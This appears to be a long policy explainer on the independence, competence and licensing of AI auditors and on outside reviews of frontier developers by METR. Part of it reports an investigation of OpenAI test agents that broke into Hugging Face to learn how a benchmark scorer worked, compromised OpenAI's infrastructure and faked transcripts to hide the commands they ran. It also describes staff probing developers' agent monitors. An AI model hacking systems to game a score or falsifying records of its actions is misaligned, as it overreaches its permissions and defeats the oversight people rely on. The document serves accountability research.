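An auditor is fully independent only if nobody with an interest in the result can influence what the auditor examines, concludes or reports. An auditor can meet New York City's independence rules and still be open to influence, for example if the company chooses which months of data to hand over. Full independence has five parts, and an auditor can have some without the others.

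| Part | What it requires | How an auditor of the CV-ranking company could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No financial stake | The auditor gains nothing if the company prospers | The auditor owns shares in the company |
| No review of one's own work | The auditor did not design or run the thing under audit | The auditor wrote the company's bias test last year |
| Freedom over scope | The auditor decides what evidence the question needs | The company rules out its largest customer's vacancies |
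| Freedom to publish | The auditor can report a bad result to the people who rely on the audit | The contract lets the company suppress the report |
| Pay that does not depend on the result | The fee is the same whatever the conclusion | The company pays a bonus for a clean report |

California has written several of these parts into law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, forbids AI auditors from auditing a company if they have an interest likely to impair their judgment, and from evaluating their own work. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An audit firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months. A reasonable fee does not count as a conflict. A companion act, CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), bars auditors who want an official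 state designation from accepting pay that depends on the result.

The California rules are weaker on scope and publication. Under AB 1405, the auditor must report any material gaps in access and anything within the scope that the audit did not assess. If the company left its largest customer out of the scope, the auditor would only have to state the scope, so readers would have to notice the omission themselves. The auditor must give the report to the company, but the act does not require anyone to publish it.

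The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American nonprofit, recommends matching the degree of independence to the purpose of the assessment. A company looking for faults before a release may learn more from a consultant who knows the tool well than from a stranger. But a rejected applicant has little reason to trust that consultant's view of whether the tool is fair.

### Three hard cases

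Suppose a consultant designed the CV-ranking company's bias test, including its metric, threshold and test CVs, and the company then hires her to audit it. She could honestly count how many updates the staff tested. But she would also have to judge whether the test can detect bias, and she would probably miss any fault she didn't see when she designed it. AB 1405 would bar her from this audit. It would apparently bar her colleagues too, because it defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation.

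The rule is harder to apply to advice. AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each failure they find. If the company adopts such a measure word for word, next year's audit will cover something close to the auditor's own design. Giving advice probably falls short of having "materially designed" a control, but that becomes harder to argue as the advice gets more detailed.

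An evaluator that takes no money from a developer, owns no shares in it and is free to publish can still depend on it for access to unreleased models. Access then works much like pay, since the evaluator could lose the chance to do the next evaluation if its report is harsh. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Under that arrangement, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how much to show them.

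Losing ties to developers is a smaller risk for an evaluator with other work. In a forum discussion, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a writer from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research says that losing official ties to developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". The same loss would threaten the survival of an organisation that exists mainly to test one developer's models. A legal right of access, like the one auditors have under the DSA, would be a better remedy than relying on evaluators to tolerate that risk.

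The third case is a nonprofit whose donors have stakes in the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. A nonprofit can refuse those companies' money and still accept grants from someone who owns shares in one of them. That donor gains from a mild report on the company, or a harsh one on a rival, even without asking for either. Donors with strong views on the dangers of AI could create pressure for harsher reports.

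A ban on all such donors might leave the nonprofit with no money. It seems more useful to ask whether losing any single donor could force the organisation to close, and whether donors have a say in what it examines or publishes. Under SB 813, designated organisations must tell the state each year about funding changes that affect their independence, so officials could at least ask these questions.

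### When the audited company chooses and pays

Most auditors face a more ordinary conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor charges the CV-ranking company €20,000 a year and expects to keep it as a client for five years. This year's fee is fixed whatever the audit finds. But if a critical first report makes the company switch to another firm, the auditor loses €80,000 in fees over the next four years. The auditor may also lose other clients who were hoping for leniency.

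The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the regulator. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system with four features.

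1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of doing the work.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
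4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked some plants in the ordinary system to compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. Ordinary auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the researchers found that 59% of the plants they re-checked exceeded it.

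| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a made-up figure attracts little attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement came from the change in system rather than from better auditors.

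Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and almost entirely at the worst polluters. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports, because it depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

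Because the four features were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the features depend on each other. In their view, auditors could take higher pay without reporting accurately if nobody re-checked their work, and even with re-checks they would have a reason to please the plant unless they were assigned at random.

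### How far Gujarat is a guide to AI

The incentive is the same wherever a client can replace its auditor, as the social network X did after its first DSA audit. But company-paid auditors do not always write what the client wants. Most of the DSA audits ended in a negative overall opinion. Everyone involved in Gujarat agreed before the experiment that the audits there were unreliable, so the gain from reform would probably be smaller where audits are already more reliable.

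Re-checking works when two people can measure the same thing in the same way. It would suit a New York bias audit very well, because the city prescribes the formula. But if two honest auditors disagreed about whether a platform's safeguards were "reasonable", there would be no right answer for deciding which of them to penalise or pay for accuracy.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors and clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. A similar system might work for auditing hiring tools, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and few organisations can evaluate them. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings. Evaluators would then have to learn how a new developer works less often, but they would also have more time to grow close to the developer.

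Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those were the plants that cleaned up. A truthful impact ratio of 0.75 has no such consequence under New York's law. Reforming how auditors are paid would give applicants in New York more reliable numbers, but it wouldn't give employers much more reason to improve them.

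The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body similar to Gujarat's central pool that would accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims about AI now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. California's SB 813 still lets companies choose among designated auditors and pay them market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the findings. A company therefore cannot pay an auditor more for a favorable finding, but it can decline to rehire one after an unfavorable finding.

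### Competence

Better incentives helped in Gujarat because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. An honest AI auditor may still not know what to look for.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, divides the necessary knowledge between two professions. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals, such as accountants, know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, but the CV-ranking company's bias tests illustrate the division. An accountant would ask for a complete list of updates and notice any without a test report, but might accept 30,000 test CVs as a large sample without realizing that most were near-copies of one another. A machine-learning engineer would probably spot the copies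 but might never ask for the list.

Few people have both technical and auditing skills, so the practical solution is a mixed team. AB 1405 requires an audit team to collectively have the necessary knowledge, including any specialist expertise. A mixed team only works if its members talk to each other. If the engineer tests the model and the accountant reads the policies, both may fail to check whether the tested model was the one in use.

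The shortage matters most in Illinois, whose audit law sets its own conditions on independence and competence. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law describes a profession "that does not exist".

### Accreditation and the AICPA–AIUC offering

Accreditation is one way to check competence. An accreditation body examines an auditor and confirms that it can do a particular kind of audit. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the American body ANAB granted its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. Even with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC 42006, accreditation for this work is weak evidence that a firm can test a model.

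A newer scheme is meant to combine the two kinds of expertise. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. In 2026 the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with AIUC-1 certification. Desai says the offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agents. Journal of Accountancy reports that it is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

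The design is promising because a company could no longer rely on good paperwork alone, and quarterly tests would catch some changes to a supplier's model. So far, most of the public information comes from firms that sell the service or have bought it. Schellman (2026), Desai's firm, announced in February that it was the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, so she has a commercial interest in the joint offering she praises. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, presents AIUC-1 as a way to put laws such as the EU AI Act into practice. AIUC-1 may help a company prepare, but it is not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

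KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own AI tools had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, covering risks such as made-up answers, unsafe content and attempts to hijack the tool through its inputs. A customer cannot tell from that number how hard the tests were. Even 900 independent trials of a single kind of failure, completed without a failure, would rule out only failure rates above about 0.33%, and these tests were spread over several kinds. Buyers should ask for the number of trials and failures in each category. They should also ask who accredits the auditors, because the owner of a standard may earn more if more companies pass.

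### How governments have begun to regulate auditors

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must list their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They must keep the documents that support their results for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to respond.

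The act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company has put in place to comply with California law. An earlier version of SB 813 defined it by outcomes, as an audit of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the act's definition, an auditor could still test a model to see whether a control works, but the state will regulate auditors mainly as examiners of controls.

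SB 813 covers a smaller group, the independent verification organisations, which the state will recognise for their expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. SB 813 explicitly does not require any company to undergo an audit, although StateScoop calls the two laws "new audit requirements".

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or damage if an approved private body had certified their system. A later version would have had courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the version that passed, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system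 of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. The early drafts might well have done so, because an injured person would have had to overcome a certificate from an assessor that the developer had chosen.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Under HB 797, a state legislative commission must study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified on the California bills.

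At the federal level, the White House and several large AI companies released an accord on 29 September 2026. According to Desai, the companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, while an independent board committee oversees the response. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore claim to have kept the commitment whether it hired a demanding evaluator with full access or the firm that designed its controls.

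Britain has considered making AI assurance a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance there fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the argument that professional standards would help. Two months later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which covers the obstacles to a trustworthy market and ways to improve the market's quality. The government that wrote it has since left office, so the roadmap may not reflect current policy.

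### Whether licensing would shut out small or critical auditors

Established firms can afford exams, fees and paperwork that a two-person audit firm or a university group cannot. They may also welcome rules that keep newcomers out. The audit firm BABL AI supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and its chief executive testified for the bill. An honest auditor could also support such rules because it loses business to careless rivals, so BABL AI's support does not show a selfish motive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists support from outside the audit industry, by the privacy group Oakland Privacy, and opposition from technology industry associations.

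California's version is fairly mild. It requires no exam or minimum qualification, and it caps the fee at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. It covers compliance audits done for someone else, so journalists who test a tool on their own initiative, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, would not need to register. A stricter law that covered every published test of an AI system would seriously threaten such work, because companies could try to silence critics by reporting them as unlicensed.

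AB 1405's treatment of accountants is harder to defend. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the bill's requirements for both independence and specialist knowledge. Those standards do require competence, but an accounting firm would answer to the Board of Accountancy, which has no obvious expertise in AI. A small firm of machine-learning specialists gets no equivalent credit for knowing how models fail.

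Critical auditors may face a greater threat from their clients than from the state. A company can drop a harsh auditor without giving a reason, while the agency in California must explain a removal and let the auditor contest it. Licensing could help small firms known for being strict if registered auditors were assigned at random, because these firms would then get their share of the work.

Licensing alone does not make auditors truthful. Gujarat already required each audit team to have four members with relevant degrees and to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the certificate. The ordinary auditors working under all of these rules still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

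## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

No law in force requires an outside audit of how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. For now, outsiders review these companies under agreements that determine what they may see and publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published several such reviews in 2026.

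### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People often call all of this work auditing, but it covers three activities.

| Activity | Question | Who does it | Access | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute | The model, sometimes before release and with its written reasoning | Set by agreement; the tester alone if the model is public |
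| Reviewing a company's risk report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | METR, for Anthropic | The report, and some internal data | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Auditing against a safety framework | Did the company do what it promised? | Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer publishes a redacted copy |

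A developer might promise to test every model for hacking ability before its own staff use it. A tester measures that ability. A reviewer assesses whether the developer can reasonably conclude from the measurement that the risk is low. An auditor compares the date of the test with the date staff got the model.

METR tests both AI models and developers' safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with the developers, and of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, done without any company's involvement. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

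The same list includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, but no audit of whether a developer followed its whole safety framework. METR comes closest to such an audit when it judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own policy.

### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports explain why the company considers the risks from its models acceptable. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February and August 2026 reports. This section concerns the risk that AI could greatly speed up the development of better AI, so that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them.

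In May 2026 METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier METR research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

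An outsider with only the public report could have made some of these criticisms. But Anthropic had also relied on unpublished results from internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

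Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report as well as the public one, and the two differed in a way that readers of the public version could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the factor as roughly two than as less than two.

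The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. These omissions matter because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. The private version therefore changed the reviewers' view of whether the threshold had been crossed, but not of how dangerous the models were. Readers can now compare the two wordings, but they cannot recalculate the estimate of 1.97.

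### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR published a longer study on the same day as that review. It made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, rather than starting from the company's argument. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

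The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
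| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In a year, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress at its earlier pace if the speedup were 1.1 times, and almost three years' worth if it were 2.9 times. The confidence interval also understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

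METR saw scores for models that Anthropic never released and learned when each became available to most employees, which product launches would not have revealed. It could also ask staff what had caused the acceleration. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had cut the work of setting up an experiment, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

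According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

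The gaps are serious because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion is most useful when competent people could read the evidence differently, and the redactions prevent one. Even the METR team was not unanimous about the factor of two. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR also had to rely on Anthropic for access and figures. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks on them to confirm the scores. Nothing suggests that the scores were wrong, but the estimate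 depends on figures from Anthropic, and everyone else has to rely on METR's account of them.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation's terms and evidence in unusual detail.

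Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned remedies. The main evidence the investigators obtained was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as it works).

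The original plan was a two-day visit. After their first report to OpenAI, the investigators returned to ask how the company had put the datasets together and to run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set of transcripts. An outsider who had to publish after the first visit would have had much weaker evidence.

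The investigators concluded from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. A log of network traffic could show the break-in but would reveal little about the motive. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of motive, since it may not reflect everything that influences the model's behaviour.

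Agents had also developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful fakes, though all the fakes it saw were small. The data was missing a small fraction of the relevant communication, and there was so much text that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators spent about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI on this work and their experiments.

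Readers of the public report can check less than the investigators could. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers without the transcripts cannot check whether the 30 passages are typical. METR could not check OpenAI's own report on the incident because it did not see the report before publication.

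The investigation was also much narrower than the kind METR had recommended in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work, which it acknowledged could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation established a good deal about what the agents did, but the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

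### How voluntary terms affect what outsiders write

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot review of the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's raw reasoning and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. Reviewers can come under pressure even before anything is redacted. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements that required their approval.

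The companies could, however, withdraw without any public announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after seeing an unfavourable draft, readers of the report would not have known. All four named companies stayed, so this did not distort their results. But unannounced withdrawal would become a bigger problem if buyers or officials began to treat participation as a sign of safety, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to leave.

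METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. Partly to preserve its access, it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. In the OpenAI investigation, METR worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It stands by its conclusions in both cases.

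Anthropic has since gone further. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This access should make outside reviewers less likely to miss evidence because they don't know to ask for it. It helps readers much less, because they still see only what remains after redaction.

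### Graded levels of assurance

Readers comparing these reviews need to know how much the reviewers took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four assurance levels that provide a scale for this.

| Level | What it requires | Feasibility, according to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An audit of particular systems over a limited time, with considerable reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice |
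| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Stronger verification, with still less taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuous verification that could rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so a level 4 audit could give great confidence that a developer's safeguards were bad.

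The proposal predates METR's later work at Anthropic, which had some features of level 2, including interviews, internal data and a question about the company as a whole. The November assessment arguably does not fully qualify as level 2, because Anthropic could refuse requests and METR could not test the unreleased models. METR wrote of its 2025 review of an Anthropic sabotage report that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

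The cost of outside reviews is a better argument against auditing every small developer than against auditing the largest, because it is small beside the revenue of a developer above the Illinois law's $500 million threshold. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about half a person-year, spent on one question at one company, and companies also have to contribute staff time. A level 2 audit would have to cover many more questions and repeat the work as models changed. METR accepts no payment from developers for these assessments and depends on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is plenty for one nonprofit, but few other evaluators could work for free on this scale.

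Secrecy is a harder problem for the proposal, because giving auditors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. At the higher levels, auditors would see more of what a company most wants to protect. Their conclusions might deserve more trust even if their published reports contained less that readers could check. Brundage and colleagues partly accept this, arguing that publication alone cannot solve the problem when many relevant details are legitimately confidential.

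Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not make structured claims about loss-of-control risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nor is there a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught a model to do well on them.

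This objection applies to some claims more than others. An auditor can already check whether a company ran a promised test before a release, or whether it protected the model's weights with the controls it described. There are no agreed criteria for judging the claim that a model will not seek control, and a more intrusive audit would not supply them. The proposed levels may therefore be useful now for promises about a company's conduct and security, but a high level attached to a general claim of safety could mislead.

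### What the EU's code of practice asks

The EU has moved towards expecting external testing. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to test these models themselves and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test them.

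A signatory can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risks the signatory has already assessed and found acceptable. This comparison involves benchmark results and any design differences that might increase the risk, so whether outsiders test the model depends partly on the developer's own tests. The second is when the signatory has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could also end up with no applicants because it offered unattractive terms.

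The code also asks signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. This protects the tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. After release, signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including those with the fewest safeguards, and to any available chains of thought. They should not take legal action over good-faith testing that meets the code's conditions.

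The company sends the AI Office any available external reports with its model report, as far as confidentiality allows, and evaluators can keep control over publishing their findings. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the company must explain why an exception applied. The public may receive only a summary without sensitive commercial information, so officials can learn that a model had no external evaluation when customers would not.

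These arrangements cover model evaluations, so they would not audit everything a company promised in its safety framework. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order measures to reduce risks and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the AI Office to announce each request for documents, so outsiders may not know how much it has used these powers in their first four months.

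### When secrecy is justified

Anthropic gives two reasons for showing information to evaluators instead of publishing it. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is a strong argument against publication, because a detailed account of how an agent can evade a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to misuse that agent. It is a weaker argument against giving access to a vetted auditor who works on company premises, although attackers can target evaluators too, as the theft of METR's access key showed.

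Anthropic gave a more specific reason for the November redactions, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions limit what outsiders can verify but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a method that speeds it up could do more harm than a poorly documented assessment. But Anthropic also profits when rivals remain slower. A reader cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest led the company to remove a particular passage. METR recorded the company's rationale without endorsing it.

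Redacting evidence about what speeds up AI research also withholds what the public would need to judge whether that research is speeding up dangerously. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Other researchers learn which measurements work by seeing which ones fail, and they cannot do that if a review publishes only its conclusion and a list of redactions.

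Developers could keep most of their secrets and still let others check the review team's judgement. A second independent team could examine the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. Developers could delay releasing figures until rivals have little to gain from them. A regulator could receive the complete report, as the European Commission does under the Digital Services Act.

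The second team would have been especially useful in November, when the evidence could be interpreted in several ways and METR's staff disagreed. Its work would have revealed nothing new to rivals and taken perhaps another half a person-year. But under a voluntary agreement, the team would have needed Anthropic's permission to take part.

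## Obstacles for small organisations

Having a second team check METR's work at Anthropic might have taken half a person-year, which is negligible for a company of Anthropic's size. At the CV-ranking company, half a person-year is 4% of the staff's total working time.

### Why the same duties weigh more on a small company

Much compliance work is the same however many customers a company has. The CV-ranking company needs one risk assessment, one testing procedure and one technical file whether it sells to 30 employers or 3,000. If that work cost €60,000, it would come to €2,000 per customer with 30 customers and €20 with 3,000. Companies with several products can also reuse their procedures. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, estimates first-year costs of about €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system and €2.88 million (about €115,000 per system) for a large one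 with 25.

When a small organisation has no compliance staff, an engineer or a founder has to do the compliance work, and must learn the law first. The German AI Association (2026), which lobbies for AI companies, cites a small legal technology firm that counted about a thousand pages of relevant rules, more than it could study systematically.

The CV-ranking tool is clearly high-risk, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. But if the company adds a feature that puts every CV into the same layout, that feature may be exempt as a narrow procedural task until it also starts to summarise the applicants. Unlike a large company with its own lawyers, a small one has to pay for advice, take on duties it may not have, or risk being wrong. The Commission promised guidelines on classification for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines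 to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

The late standards leave small companies little time to prepare. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), an industry position paper, argues that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. If that is right, any standard published after early December 2026 will come too late for the duties that start in December 2027. So far, only the quality management standard is ready. A large provider can assign staff to work from the drafts and redo the work if the final text differs.

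Auditors are scarce too, and an audit firm with more requests than it can handle has reason to take the larger client. A small company may also lack the data for a reliable test. If it sells a hiring tool to three hospitals, it may not have seen enough qualified men apply for nursing jobs to tell whether the tool treats them fairly. It could add CVs from its other customers, but those would mostly be for other jobs.

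### Small deployers and small audit firms

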